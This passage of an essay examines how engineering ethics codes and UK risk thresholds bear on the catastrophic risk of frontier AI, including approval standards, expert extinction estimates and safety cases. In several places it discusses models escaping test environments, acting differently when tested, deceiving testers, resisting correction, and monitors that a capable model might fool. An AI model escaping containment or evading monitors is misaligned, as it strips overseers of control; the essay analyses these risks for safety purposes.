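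AI companies have also begun to ask for standards. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for common measurements of frontier (the most capable) systems and shared protocols for reporting incidents.

### What binds members and what only advises them

The IEEE Code binds every member. Since April 2021, members have had one central place to report misconduct, under a process that can lead to sanctions (*IEEE Revises Reporting Process for Professional Ethics Violations*, The Institute, 2021). Members and employees also "agree to be bound" by a separate code of conduct, which requires, for example, respect for others in IEEE activities (IEEE, 2014).

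*Ethically Aligned Design* doesn't bind anyone. According to a notice in the first edition, its views do not necessarily reflect the IEEE's official position, and in 2016 the IEEE invited people and organisations to adopt parts of it at their discretion. The IEEE's technical standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. An IEEE member could therefore ignore every recommendation on advanced AI without breaking a rule that mentions the technology.

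But a code can give advice some force. IEEE members promise to "strive to comply with ethical design and sustainable development practices", and the code does not define these practices, so a member could reasonably look for them in the IEEE's own guidance and standards. This argument is weaker because the finished edition left out the chapter on advanced AI.

The Software Engineering Code, which the IEEE Computer Society and the ACM wrote together in the 1990s, makes a similar connection more explicitly (the text is available as IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*). Under clause 3.06, software engineers should work to follow the most appropriate professional standards available and depart from them only for ethical or technical reasons. A good voluntary standard for training dangerous models would therefore become the default for anyone who follows the code. The code is meant to apply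 to anyone who calls themselves a software engineer or wants to become one, whether or not they belong to either society. But it sets no penalties, so engineers outside both societies have only a moral obligation to follow it.

### The test for approving software

Clause 1.03 of the Software Engineering Code may be the most demanding rule in any of these documents. Engineers should approve software only if they have "a well-founded belief that it is safe". The software must also meet its specifications, pass appropriate tests, and not reduce quality of life or privacy, or harm the environment.

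Clause 1.03 puts the burden of proof on the engineer who approves the software. An engineer who has no evidence of danger still needs evidence of safety, whereas the ACM Code lets a team deploy an unpredictable system as long as it keeps reassessing the risks. The clause also lists safety separately from tests, so a model that passes all its tests may still not meet the requirement. Engineers can approve software at many stages, so the clause might apply to a decision to use a model inside the company, or even to start a training run, although it was probably written with finished products in mind.

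It is harder to say what would make such a belief well founded for a frontier model. The best evidence would be that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. If experts try hard to get help with a biological weapon and the model cannot provide it, the engineer has good reason to believe it is safe in that respect. But testers can miss abilities, and this kind of evidence becomes unavailable as models improve.

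If a model does have dangerous abilities, the engineer needs evidence that it will not use them. Suppose testers give it *n* independent tasks and it never misbehaves. If its true rate of misbehaviour is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean trials, the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the model then performs a million similar tasks a day, it could still misbehave about 300 times a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean trials.

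Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. They may not if an attacker is looking for the one request that works, or if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Engineers could support the test results by examining how the model reaches its decisions, as the IEEE's committee recommended in 2016, but this helps only as far as they can understand what they find. The safety record of earlier models is also useful, though less so if the new one is much more capable.

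Containment and monitoring can limit the damage if the model misbehaves. An engineer can test these directly, for example by having colleagues try to break out of the closed environment, but a model may find a way out that they missed. Reviewers with no stake in the release can check all this evidence. In other safety-critical industries, engineers combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

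The code doesn't seem to require engineers to rule out a catastrophe before approving a model with seriously dangerous abilities. Its duties apply "as appropriate", its preamble warns against treating the clauses as a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, and in engineering "safe" rarely means free of all risk. A stricter reading of clause 1.03 might prevent engineers from ever approving such a model, because none of this evidence rules out a catastrophe. But on any reasonable reading, an engineer cannot approve a model merely because nobody has proved it dangerous, or because a competitor is about to release a similar one.

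Under clause 1.03, the engineer whose manager wants to log her model's escape from its test environment as a minor fault should withhold her approval. The clause requires a well-founded belief that the model is safe, which she can hardly have until someone explains how it escaped and shows that it cannot escape again. She doesn't need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to reach this conclusion. But the clause covers only her own approval, and her manager may be able to find someone else to approve it.

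## Does the engineer's duty to public safety extend to human extinction?

Engineering societies introduced the "hold paramount" wording in the 1970s, four decades before the IEEE did. They were dealing with kickback scandals and antitrust cases at the time, and probably weren't thinking about extinction. Whether the duty extends that far depends on what "paramount" and "the public" mean, what engineers are competent to do, and how far ahead they can plan.

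### From the client to the public

In 1877 Gabriel Leverich, the secretary of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), proposed a resolution that would have made it unprofessional for engineers to keep working after their employers overruled them on serious risks to life and property. The board rejected it. According to Hoke (2007), ASCE's general counsel, most of the society's leaders believed that no respectable engineer would put business above the public's welfare, so they thought the rule was unnecessary and perhaps insulting.

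The first engineering codes gave priority to clients. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers told members to treat protecting a client's or employer's interests as their first professional obligation (Luegenbiehl and Davis, *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, 1992). Their duties to the public were mostly to inform it about engineering. ASCE's first code, from 1914, had six rules about clients and fellow engineers and none about the public.

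In 1947 all eight major engineering societies adopted or assented to a joint code. It required engineers to have "due regard for the safety of life and health of the public", as quoted by the training company PDHengineer. Like the IEEE's code before 2017, it still let engineers weigh safety against other concerns. Almost all the societies replaced this kind of wording with "hold paramount" in the mid-1970s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Engineering Ethics*.

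ASCE's board endorsed the new clause in principle in April 1975 and formally approved it on 25 September 1976. Hoke (2011) explains that two ASCE committees had found no mention of public welfare in the old code, although they considered it the engineer's primary concern. The US vice-president, Spiro Agnew, had also recently resigned over an investigation into kickbacks on an engineering contract. The board went ahead despite an objection from ASCE's disciplinary committee that the new code was ambiguous and hard to enforce. NSPE's *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers*, a dated list of amendments, does not record when NSPE adopted the phrase.

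### What "paramount" does

The clause ranks public safety above the engineer's other duties. ASCE (2014) notes that its code now words the duty of loyalty to a client so that this duty cannot conflict with public safety. NSPE contrasts engineers with lawyers and doctors, whose first obligation is to a client or patient.

Luegenbiehl and Davis interpret the ranking strictly: a lower-ranked consideration matters only when the options are equal on the higher-ranked ones. In their example, an engineer learns that the president of her professional society pays bribes. She may consider her profession's reputation only when choosing between options that protect the public equally well.

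Taken literally, the clause would stop most engineering, because a slightly safer tunnel would always be better than an affordable one. Engineers therefore need some idea of what is safe enough, which the clause doesn't provide. *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* treats the clause as a rule about reasoning, under which engineers must put the public's welfare first in their professional judgements but may disagree about what that involves in a particular case.

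Engineers usually rely on technical standards to decide what is safe enough. The NSPE Code lets them approve only documents that conform to applicable standards, but new technologies often have none yet. Luegenbiehl and Davis note that Challenger's booster seals were so new that Lund had no manual of safety specifications to consult. In a student essay on the NSPE Code, Le, Bernal and Hammil raise a similar problem about Tesla's Autopilot. Its engineers could say they had put safety first, because by Tesla's figures the system was much safer than human drivers. But they had also accepted that it might injure a car's occupants to spare pedestrians. The students conclude that engineers need to discuss how much risk to life is acceptable.

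### Who is the public?

Luegenbiehl and Davis define "the public" as the people who are vulnerable to an engineer's work because they lack information, technical knowledge or time to deliberate. They reach this definition by asking what rational engineers would want the word to mean in a rule that bound them all. They reject "everyone" because a danger would then count only if it threatened everybody more or less equally, and engineers could ignore one that affected only children. Reading the word as "anyone" would forbid engineers to put even one person at risk, so they would have to give up building aeroplanes and chemical plants.

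Someone can therefore be part of the public for one danger and not for another. The Challenger astronauts knew about the ice on the boosters and could have called off the launch because of it, so they were not part of the public for that danger. But they were part of the public for the danger from the faulty seals, which they didn't know about. Lund could have met his duty by refusing to approve the launch or by insisting that someone brief the astronauts and let them decide.

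Nearly everyone alive fits this definition, because hardly anyone can judge what a new AI model might do. Extinction is one of the few dangers that would affect everyone equally, so it would count even under the first definition, which Luegenbiehl and Davis rejected as too weak. An AI company might reply that it has published its warnings, so people now know the risk. But the astronauts knew about the ice and could have acted on that knowledge, whereas someone who has read every safety report a company publishes still can't stop its next training run.

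Luegenbiehl and Davis's reason for the clause also applies to AI. Without a shared rule, an engineer who objects to a dangerous job can object only as a private person, and her employer can replace her with someone more willing to do it. The rule protects engineers, and the people they care about, from what other engineers might otherwise agree to do. AI engineers have a strong interest in such a rule, since a mistake at a rival laboratory could kill them too.

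It is harder to say whether the public includes people not yet born. They have no information and no chance to deliberate, so they seem as vulnerable as anyone could be. But Davis (2019), in *Temporal Limits on What Engineers Can Plan*, doubts that engineers originally meant to include them. Davis suggests that engineering societies added clauses on the environment and sustainable development partly because "the public" arguably left out future generations.

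The NSPE Code's clause on future generations is weak. In January 2006, NSPE's board approved a rule that engineers "shall strive" to follow the principles of sustainable development in order to protect the environment for future generations. In July 2007, its House of Delegates changed "shall strive" to "are encouraged". NSPE (2026) describes the change as refining the language, but it turned a duty into a recommendation.

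The clause also protects the environment and natural resources on the assumption that future generations will exist to use them. Causing a catastrophe that killed everyone but left the environment intact would not obviously breach it. The clause could even count against including future generations in "the public", because if their safety were already paramount, it would be odd for NSPE merely to encourage engineers to protect their environment. The IEEE Code's promise on sustainable development doesn't mention future generations.

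Some future people will exist whatever engineers do now, and a permanent dystopia would harm them. It seems reasonable to count them as part of the public, since an engineer who designs a dam should think about children born after it is built. Extinction would prevent people from existing, and it is not obvious that this makes them unsafe. Davis asks whether engineers should ignore generations that might never exist because earlier ones destroyed the resources they needed, but does not answer.

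Uncertainty about whether the duty covers future generations may rarely affect what an engineer should do. Sudden extinction would kill about eight billion living people, and the duty to them is by itself a strong enough reason to prevent it. The uncertainty would matter more if humanity died out slowly, or if an engineer had to decide how much worse extinction is than a disaster with some survivors.

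### Is anyone competent to build such a system?

The second canon of the NSPE Code restricts engineers to work within their competence. In the version on the page for NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, they may take on an assignment only when qualified by education or experience in the specific technical fields involved. This suggests an argument against the most dangerous AI projects that doesn't depend on estimating the risk:

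1. Engineers may take on work only if they are qualified in the technical fields it involves.
2. Building an AI system more capable than its makers involves keeping that system under control.
3. Nobody is yet qualified, by education or experience, to keep such a system under control.

If all three premises are true, any engineer who builds such a system breaches the canon, however small they think the danger is.

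The first premise needs an exception, since an engineer may coordinate a whole project if qualified engineers sign off each technical part. An AI company could find engineers to sign off its data centres and networks, but if the third premise is true, nobody could sign off the control of its AI systems.

Better tools alone would not solve this problem. In Case 98-3, NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered an engineer who bought a CD-ROM advertised as making the design of any construction project as easy as clicking a mouse. The board found it unethical for him to offer design services on that basis, because he had no experience in the field. A team that relied on one AI model to control another but could not judge the result would face a similar objection.

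The second premise is too broad. Chess programs play far better than the people who write them, and nobody has trouble controlling them. The premise is more plausible for systems that can act in many fields and might resist correction. Controlling those systems is part of engineering them, just as accounting for load is part of designing a bridge.

The third premise is partly a matter of degree. Engineers can contain and monitor today's models to some extent, though the break-in at Hugging Face showed that they sometimes fail. They have much less experience with systems that surpass people at most tasks, and a qualification in machine learning does not replace that experience.

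A bigger problem is that the argument seems to rule out too much. Le and colleagues discuss the Museum of the Future in Dubai, whose engineers used AI to help design its complicated steel frame. The first people to build anything lack experience of building it, so under a strict reading of the canon, those engineers might have been unethical for trying something new. Buildings like theirs might then never exist.

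According to Davis, engineers usually introduce a new product in stages, from laboratory tests to pilots, field tests and ordinary use, and keep monitoring it afterwards. They don't like to go far beyond their existing data. This account suggests that engineers need to be competent to take the next step, even if they don't yet know how to complete the later ones. By this standard, a team could train a slightly more capable model if it had learned to control the previous one and could recover from a failure. It could not make a large increase in capability, or take any step where the first serious failure might be irreversible.

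The argument then depends on whether experience with weaker systems carries over to stronger ones. Testers may learn little about a model that can deceive them by studying one that can't. If so, a small increase in capability could take the team well outside its competence, and testing in stages would give false reassurance. Since this is uncertain, the canon supports a demanding duty to show that the next step is within the team's competence, but not a general ban on building more capable AI. A team that cannot predict which dangerous abilities its next model will have would find that duty hard to meet.

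It is also unclear whom the canon binds. Davis does not count software engineering as engineering proper, because its practitioners are trained differently. If Davis is right, many AI developers fall outside the engineering profession, though the ACM and IEEE codes have their own competence rules.

### Planning beyond two or three generations

Davis uses the same canon to argue that engineers should not plan for the distant future. Davis's example is the Yucca Mountain repository in Nevada, which was to hold 77,000 tonnes of highly radioactive waste for at least 10,000 years. The project had cost $9 billion by 2011, when it stopped because Congress had ended its funding. Davis thinks a million years would have been a better target, because the waste would still be dangerous after 10,000 years.

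The argument starts from the claim that engineering usually works because engineers document their work, and later engineers inspect, repair and update it. The Brooklyn Bridge would probably have become unsafe long ago if nobody had cleaned and painted its cables. The oldest engineering works still in use are about 150 years old, and the profession is less than four centuries old.

Planning for even a few centuries would therefore leave engineers with two options. They could try to guarantee a continuous succession of trained engineers, which would mean planning schools, careers and a supply of students for generations. Or they could design something simple enough to survive without engineers, even through a collapse of civilisation. Davis thinks the result might resemble the Great Pyramid more than anything engineers have built. Neither option is part of engineering as it is now taught and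 practised.

Davis concludes that engineers can plan, as engineers, for two or three generations at most, and that they should refuse to work on a project like Yucca Mountain, or limit their part to something like storing the waste safely for that long, until a better solution is available. They cannot go ahead without an adequate solution just to please an employer, because their paramount duty is to the public. Davis accepts that society still has to deal with the waste. But if engineers refuse, people with less relevant skill may do the work, which could leave the public less safe.

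Mitcham (2021), in *Engineering Existential Risks*, applies this argument to threats to humanity's survival. Mitcham, a philosopher of technology, criticizes Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* for discussing dangerous technologies without considering engineering as their source. Ord suggests that humanity might slow technological development while its wisdom catches up with its power. Mitcham thinks engineers could help by accepting a professional duty to refuse projects that need planning beyond the reasonable limits of their competence. This might bring "a small measure of probity" to engineering and discourage work that creates existential risks.

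The proposal fits some AI risks better than others. Davis assumes that engineers will be around to find and correct faults. A system that resisted correction would undermine that assumption while its makers were still alive, and a system that nobody could ever shut down would have effects far beyond the period they plan for. An engineer asked to build either system could reasonably invoke Davis's argument.

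But most AI projects don't involve planning for centuries. A company may replace a model within months, and the model could still cause a catastrophe in that time. An engineer could follow Mitcham's rule and build it anyway, because the specification doesn't extend beyond next year. The rule was meant for products that have to last too long, whereas the worry about AI is that a short-lived product could do permanent damage. The argument from competence is more useful here than the one about time.

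Mitcham argues that engineers who create risks must ensure that others will be around to reduce them. A strict version of this rule might also forbid useful work on safeguards meant to keep AI under human control for many generations, because those safeguards would themselves need very long-term planning.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison. Davis doubts the argument implies that engineers should have opposed the first nuclear power plants, even though nobody had a proven way to dispose of the waste. One reason is that engineers at the time may have had good grounds to expect a solution, such as burning the waste in reactors or sending it into the sun. Some of those ideas no longer look promising. AI developers who expect to solve the problem of control later are in a similar position, so they should be able to explain why they expect to succeed. They may also have less time, because radioactive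 waste can sit in temporary storage while people look for a better solution, whereas an uncontrolled AI system might cause serious harm before they find one.

### How NSPE applies the duty to AI

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review has applied the paramountcy clause to AI on a much smaller scale. In Case 16-5, *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare*, an engineer helps a car manufacturer assess the risks of a driverless system. If a crash is unavoidable, the system could either protect its passengers or hit a telephone pole, injuring them to avoid killing a pedestrian. The board decided that the engineer must participate fully in the assessment, state any safety concerns clearly and look for technical ways to reduce the risks. If necessary, he should propose further study before the company uses the system. He should also tell the team that the car should above all minimise harm, so that the fewest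 people are affected.

The board relied on Case 96-4, about software for nuclear, air and water facilities. The software had passed its tests, but the engineer knew it might not meet new draft standards. Further tests would delay its use by at least six months and cost the client a lot of money. The board decided that the engineer should recommend the tests on technical grounds alone, and that the company should consider the business consequences separately. By the same reasoning, an AI engineer who knows of a better test for dangerous abilities should recommend it, even if it delays a release.

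In both cases, the engineer advises and the company decides. Luegenbiehl and Davis require more for the astronauts, who they argue should have had the chance to refuse the risk themselves. The rule about affecting the fewest people is also hard to apply to extinction. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which could outweigh many ordinary accidents. But the board was comparing the outcomes of a crash that was certain to happen, and gave no method for comparing probabilities.

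The board's more recent opinion on AI, which NSPE (2025) announced, is about engineers who use AI as a tool. In Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an environmental engineer uses AI to draft a report and some design documents. He checks the report thoroughly but gives the designs only a cursory review, and his client finds that they omit key safety features. The board criticised him for sharing the client's data with the AI software without permission and for failing to keep proper control of the designs.

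That requirement of control could matter for advanced AI. Under the NSPE definition that the board quotes, the engineer in charge must be actively involved from conception to completion, and reviewing finished documents is not enough. An AI company that let a model design its successor and had engineers check the result afterwards would not meet this standard. The board didn't discuss such a case, and the definition applies to licensed engineers, but this opinion is more relevant to the problem of control than the opinion on driverless cars.

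NSPE's Case 25-5, *Social Media Criticism*, is relevant to engineers who want to warn the public about AI. An engineer had informally reviewed parts of another firm's bridge design and posted a video calling it unsafe. The board did not think this review gave him enough knowledge of the facts, and it questioned whether he was qualified to judge the bridge. The competence canon applies to warnings as well as to building, and an engineer who publicly calls a particular model an extinction risk should therefore have good evidence and relevant expertise.

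NSPE goes further in its policy statements. NSPE (2021) asked the US standards agency NIST to recommend that AI projects have a licensed engineer, or someone similarly qualified, responsible for protecting the public, including anyone an AI application might affect. In its current position statement on AI, NSPE calls for licensure standards for people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with "a direct impact on public safety". It also calls for rigorous testing and continuous monitoring, particularly in areas such as energy, water and health care. The statement does not mention catastrophe or extinction.

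Other engineering bodies have focused on how engineers use AI in their own work. ASCE (2024) holds that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's professional judgement. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) states that engineers remain responsible for the final decision when they use AI. NSPE's position statement is more relevant to frontier developers because it covers the people who build AI systems. But a developer could argue that a general-purpose model has no "direct" impact on public safety until someone connects it to a power grid or asks it for help with a weapon.

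## How much risk does the duty allow when experts disagree about the odds?

None of the codes gives a numerical limit for acceptable risk. Engineers who need one can borrow it from the regulators of dangerous industries, who decide, for example, how much risk a chemical plant may pose to nearby housing. Such a limit gives a rough idea of how low an engineer would have to believe the risk from advanced AI is before calling it safe.

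### How regulators turn "safe" into numbers

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published a well-known scheme in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The scheme builds on one that HSE had devised for nuclear power stations, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, links its own decisions to the 2001 scheme.

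HSE divides risks into three regions. It rules out activities in the "unacceptable" region whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons. It treats risks in the "broadly acceptable" region as trivial. People tolerate the risks in between for benefits such as jobs or electricity. Whoever creates such a risk has to assess it properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable, and review it from time to time.

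A risk is broadly acceptable if each person's chance of dying from it is no more than 1 in a million a year. It is unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear it "in the wider interest of society". Risks in most industries are far below these upper limits. About 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work in 1999/2000, and gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year in the late 1990s.

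A limit on individual risk barely covers accidents that kill many people at once, so HSE has a second limit for those. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if engineers expect it more often than once in 5,000 years. HSE derived its criteria for such accidents from the case of Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk from industrial installations just tolerable after improvements and a discussion in Parliament. Limits like this normally get stricter as the possible death toll rises.

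HSE calls its figures guidelines, "not intended to be rigid benchmarks". Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that engineers still often get them wrong. No professional code adopts the figures. They are evidence of what one experienced regulator means by "safe", but an American software developer has no duty to follow them.

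### A 1% chance of extinction

Suppose an engineer thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction in the next ten years. If the yearly risk *p* is constant, then (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.99, and *p* is about 0.001. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this way each year. This is ten times HSE's limit for the public. It is also the most that HSE would accept for workers in the most dangerous jobs, but here everyone in the world would face it, including children and pensioners.

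| Chance of extinction in ten years | Yearly risk to each person | Compared with HSE's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 in 95 | About 100 times the public limit |
| 1% | About 1 in 1,000 | Ten times the public limit |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 10,000 | At the public limit |
| 0.001% | About 1 in a million | At the edge of "broadly acceptable" |

The individual limit is lenient here because it doesn't depend on how many people share the risk. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 to each of eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year. HSE notes that a low average risk to each person can add up to a total that society won't accept.

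The societal limit accounts for the number of deaths, but someone has to extend it from 50 deaths to eight billion. One simple way is to keep the expected deaths per year constant. Fifty deaths once in 5,000 years is an average of 0.01 deaths a year. The permitted frequency for eight billion deaths is then 0.01 divided by eight billion, or once in 800 billion years, which is nearly 60 times the age of the universe. A 1% risk over ten years is about 800 million times that frequency.

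This calculation is only an illustration. HSE designed the limit for a single major industrial site and warns that it may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The calculation also assumes that the frequency multiplied by the number of deaths should stay constant, but a regulator could reasonably require the frequency to fall faster than the deaths rise. No engineer could demonstrate a rate of once in 800 billion years, and natural hazards probably exceed that rate too, since the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck only 66 million years ago. The comparison with the individual limit is more useful because it needs no extrapolation, and a 1% risk still exceeds that limit.

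### What AI researchers say

The engineer's 1% was only an assumption. The largest survey on the question, conducted in 2023, included 2,778 AI researchers, about 15% of those invited. One version of the question asked them for the probability of advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

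This version set no time limit, so it is hard to compare with HSE's figures. If the typical respondent had a century in mind, 5% is about 1 in 2,000 a year, or five times the public limit. A 5% risk would meet the limit only if it were spread over more than 500 years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% among respondents who considered the next 100 years, or about 1 in 640 a year. But the questions also covered disempowerment, which could leave people alive, so the risk of death is somewhat lower than these conversions suggest.

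Low response rates matter because people who worry about a subject may be more willing to answer questions about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk* gives an extreme example, in which the audience at a public Harvard University event answered a similar question beforehand and gave a mean estimate of 50.5%. They had chosen to attend an event on existential risk, so their answers are poor evidence of what anyone else thinks. The researchers' survey was much broader, but it is now three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

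Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts a question closer to professional ethics, and 78% agreed or strongly agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But many knew little about the arguments, and only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. The sample is small, and people can be concerned about a risk they think is very unlikely. Still, the result makes it hard to present concern about catastrophe as a fringe position in the field.

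Prominent individuals disagree far more than these averages suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gathers their estimates from secondary lists. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the risk below 0.01%. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, puts it at 20%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.9%. They don't all mean the same thing by "doom" or have the same period in mind. If LeCun was thinking of the next century, his figure is at most one in a million a year, which HSE would regard as broadly acceptable. Bengio's figure over the same period would be far into the unacceptable region. So the experts disagree about whether there is a safety problem at all, as well as how big it is.

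### Opinions and failure rates

Nobody can count extinctions the way HSE could count the construction workers who died. A researcher who answers "5%" is therefore expressing a degree of confidence, and averaging 1,321 such answers does not produce a failure rate. An engineer who used a number like this in a calculation for a bridge would rightly be asked where it came from.

Sceptics also have specific reasons to think the odds are very low. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collects dozens of these reasons to argue against them. Some sceptics think that AI far beyond human ability is centuries away, or that nobody can see a path to it from current methods. Others say that people could always switch a dangerous system off, or that a machine won't try to preserve itself unless someone programs it to. In 2009 an expert panel convened by AAAI, the AI researchers' society, expressed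 "overall skepticism" about a large-scale loss of control. In a 2023 open letter, the British Computer Society similarly called AI a force for good and not an existential threat.

Events have weakened some of these reasons. The claim that capable AI is centuries away was easier to defend before models could carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face although nobody had programmed them to, which counts against the idea that developers will get only the behaviour they ask for. The attack doesn't show that the models acted to preserve themselves, or that people could not have switched them off.

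Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, has an objection that doesn't depend on the state of the technology. He points out that doomsday scenarios involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", and that the scenario fails if any one of them does. This is a good point about probability, but it is reassuring only if the chances are small enough. Suppose a catastrophe within ten years requires five things to happen. If each has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is about 3%, which is 30 times the level that would meet HSE's public limit. The total would fall to that level if each step had about a one-in-four chance.

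People who estimate such steps separately can also forget that one makes the next more likely. For example, a model that can deceive its testers is probably better at avoiding shutdown. There may also be more than one route to disaster. Yampolskiy's main example is someone who builds a dangerous AI on purpose, which removes several of Shermer's conditions. Yampolskiy goes too far in calling this argument undeniable, since such a person would still need the means to build one and would have to get past everyone else's defences.

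Yampolskiy also accuses the sceptics of a conflict of interest, because AI researchers' careers and share options depend on building AI freely. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't refute them. Safety researchers have an interest too, because they need people to believe in the problem they work on.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* concedes that no "objective" probability is available but argues that expert estimates should still inform decisions. Engineering practice supports this view. HSE expects people to assess risks using the best scientific evidence or, where that is lacking, the best scientific advice. Where uncertainty is high, it may give more weight to the severity of the consequences than to their likelihood. It also recognises that society may refuse some risks because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". A regulator can ban something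 without an agreed probability. Britain prohibited the chemical 2-naphthylamine in 1967 because it caused cancer and was so hard to contain that nobody could be confident of any control measure.

An engineer who isn't sure whom to believe also can't assume that the risk is zero. Suppose she gives 90% weight to experts who think there is no danger in the next ten years and 10% to experts who put it at 5%. Her estimate should then be about 0.5%, five times what HSE's public limit would allow. To get below the limit, she would have to give the sceptics more than 98% weight. But anyone could use this reasoning to stop any project by describing a terrible enough outcome. She should therefore give weight only to people who can explain how the catastrophe would happen and point to evidence for some of the steps. Researchers who worry about AI can now do this for escapes from test environments, but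 much less well for the later steps that would lead to extinction.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, worry that tying safety to extinction could make people who reject predictions of extinction resist safety measures too. They reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed. Much of this work addresses ordinary engineering problems, such as noisy data, attacks on models, and poor monitoring. Their search ended in November 2023 and left out much of the unreviewed work where researchers discuss extinction, so the review probably understates interest in it. But their practical point seems right, because two colleagues who disagree about the odds of extinction by a factor of a thousand can still agree to test a model for dangerous abilities and monitor what it does.

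### Benefits and consent

Refusing to build AI also means giving up the benefits it could bring. A 1% risk of extinction over ten years amounts to about eight million expected deaths a year, while roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes. If advanced AI could prevent more than about one in eight of those deaths, someone who counted only expected deaths among the living could argue for accepting the risk. HSE makes a similar argument on a smaller scale about electricity, which kills a few people every year but saves many more by providing light, heat and life support.

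HSE wouldn't accept this argument for a risk of 1 in 1,000 to the public, because benefits normally count only once a risk is below the unacceptable region. One could object that this rule is too strict for a technology that might save millions of lives. But the trade-off is rarely between having AI and never having it. If a few years of further work would make the system much safer, waiting costs a few years of its benefits, whereas extinction would end them permanently. Less dangerous systems might also provide many of the same medicines in the meantime. The calculation is most favourable to building when delay would not reduce the risk. (Whether a careful developer should build because a careless one otherwise will is a separate argument.)

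The eight million expected deaths would also be among people who never agreed to the risk. Luegenbiehl and Davis wanted the Challenger astronauts to have the chance to refuse, but nobody could offer that chance to the whole world. If one person's refusal could stop a project, there would be no power stations, so individual consent can't be a condition for every risk that engineers impose on the public.

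HSE's scheme has two partial substitutes. First, its limit for people who have a risk imposed on them is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. Second, society judges what is tolerable, through public consultation and the democratic process, and may demand stricter controls than the estimated risk alone would justify. For example, after four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, although the historic risk of death was low.

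By this standard, the public has given little consent to the risks of advanced AI. Ministers and Parliament considered the risk at Canvey Island, and the people who lived there could at least vote. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill live in countries with no authority over the companies that might cause it. An engineer can't fix that alone, but it gives her a reason not to treat her company's decision to accept a risk as the public's decision.

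### Affirmative safety and safety cases

Experts may not agree on the odds for a long time, but regulators can get around some of the disagreement by deciding who has to produce the evidence. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that their activities keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. This requirement would be the same for all of these developers, however likely they think a catastrophe is. A developer who thinks the risk is negligible should be able to explain why, and if the explanation is good, the project can go ahead. The "well-founded belief" test in the Software Engineering Code places a similar burden on individual engineers.

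Other industries already work this way. The designer of a nuclear reactor has to show that the core would be damaged less than once in 10,000 years. For AI, Wasil and colleagues suggest a limit of 1 in 100,000 each for a widespread loss of control and for AI-enabled biological weapons, though they stress that the figures are illustrative. They don't say what period these limits cover. If it were ten years, 1 in 100,000 would match HSE's figure of one in a million a year. But if the limit applied separately to each model, and developers released ten such models a year, the combined risk could reach HSE's limit for the public.

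The developer could offer several kinds of evidence:

- Behavioural evidence comes from what the model does in tests. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice helps to train the model and an expert then checks whether it learned the task or merely learned to tell the novice what they wanted to hear.
- Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. Developers could deliberately train one model to follow instructions only when it thinks someone is watching, and another to follow them always. If the two give identical answers in a test, the developers have to tell them apart from their internal workings alone.
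- Developmental evidence comes from how the developers built the system, and could include mathematical proofs that some part of it has a safe property.

Wasil and colleagues also want evidence about the organisation, including its security, safety culture and ability to respond to an emergency. They acknowledged in 2024 that research into models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that would significantly strengthen an argument for safety.

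Developers could combine such evidence in a safety case. They would start with a main claim, such as "this model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe", and divide it into smaller claims until engineers can support each one with evidence. This helps with events too rare to test directly. Suppose a model has a 1 in 50 chance of ever trying to escape, monitors have a 1 in 50 chance of missing the attempt, and the closed environment has a 1 in 40 chance of failing. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000, and engineers can test the monitors and the environment without waiting for a disaster.

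The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If a model clever enough to try to escape could also always fool the monitors, the monitors would add no protection and the risk would be 1 in 2,000. A good safety case therefore has to show that its defences won't fail together, which is especially difficult when the model may be looking for weaknesses in them.

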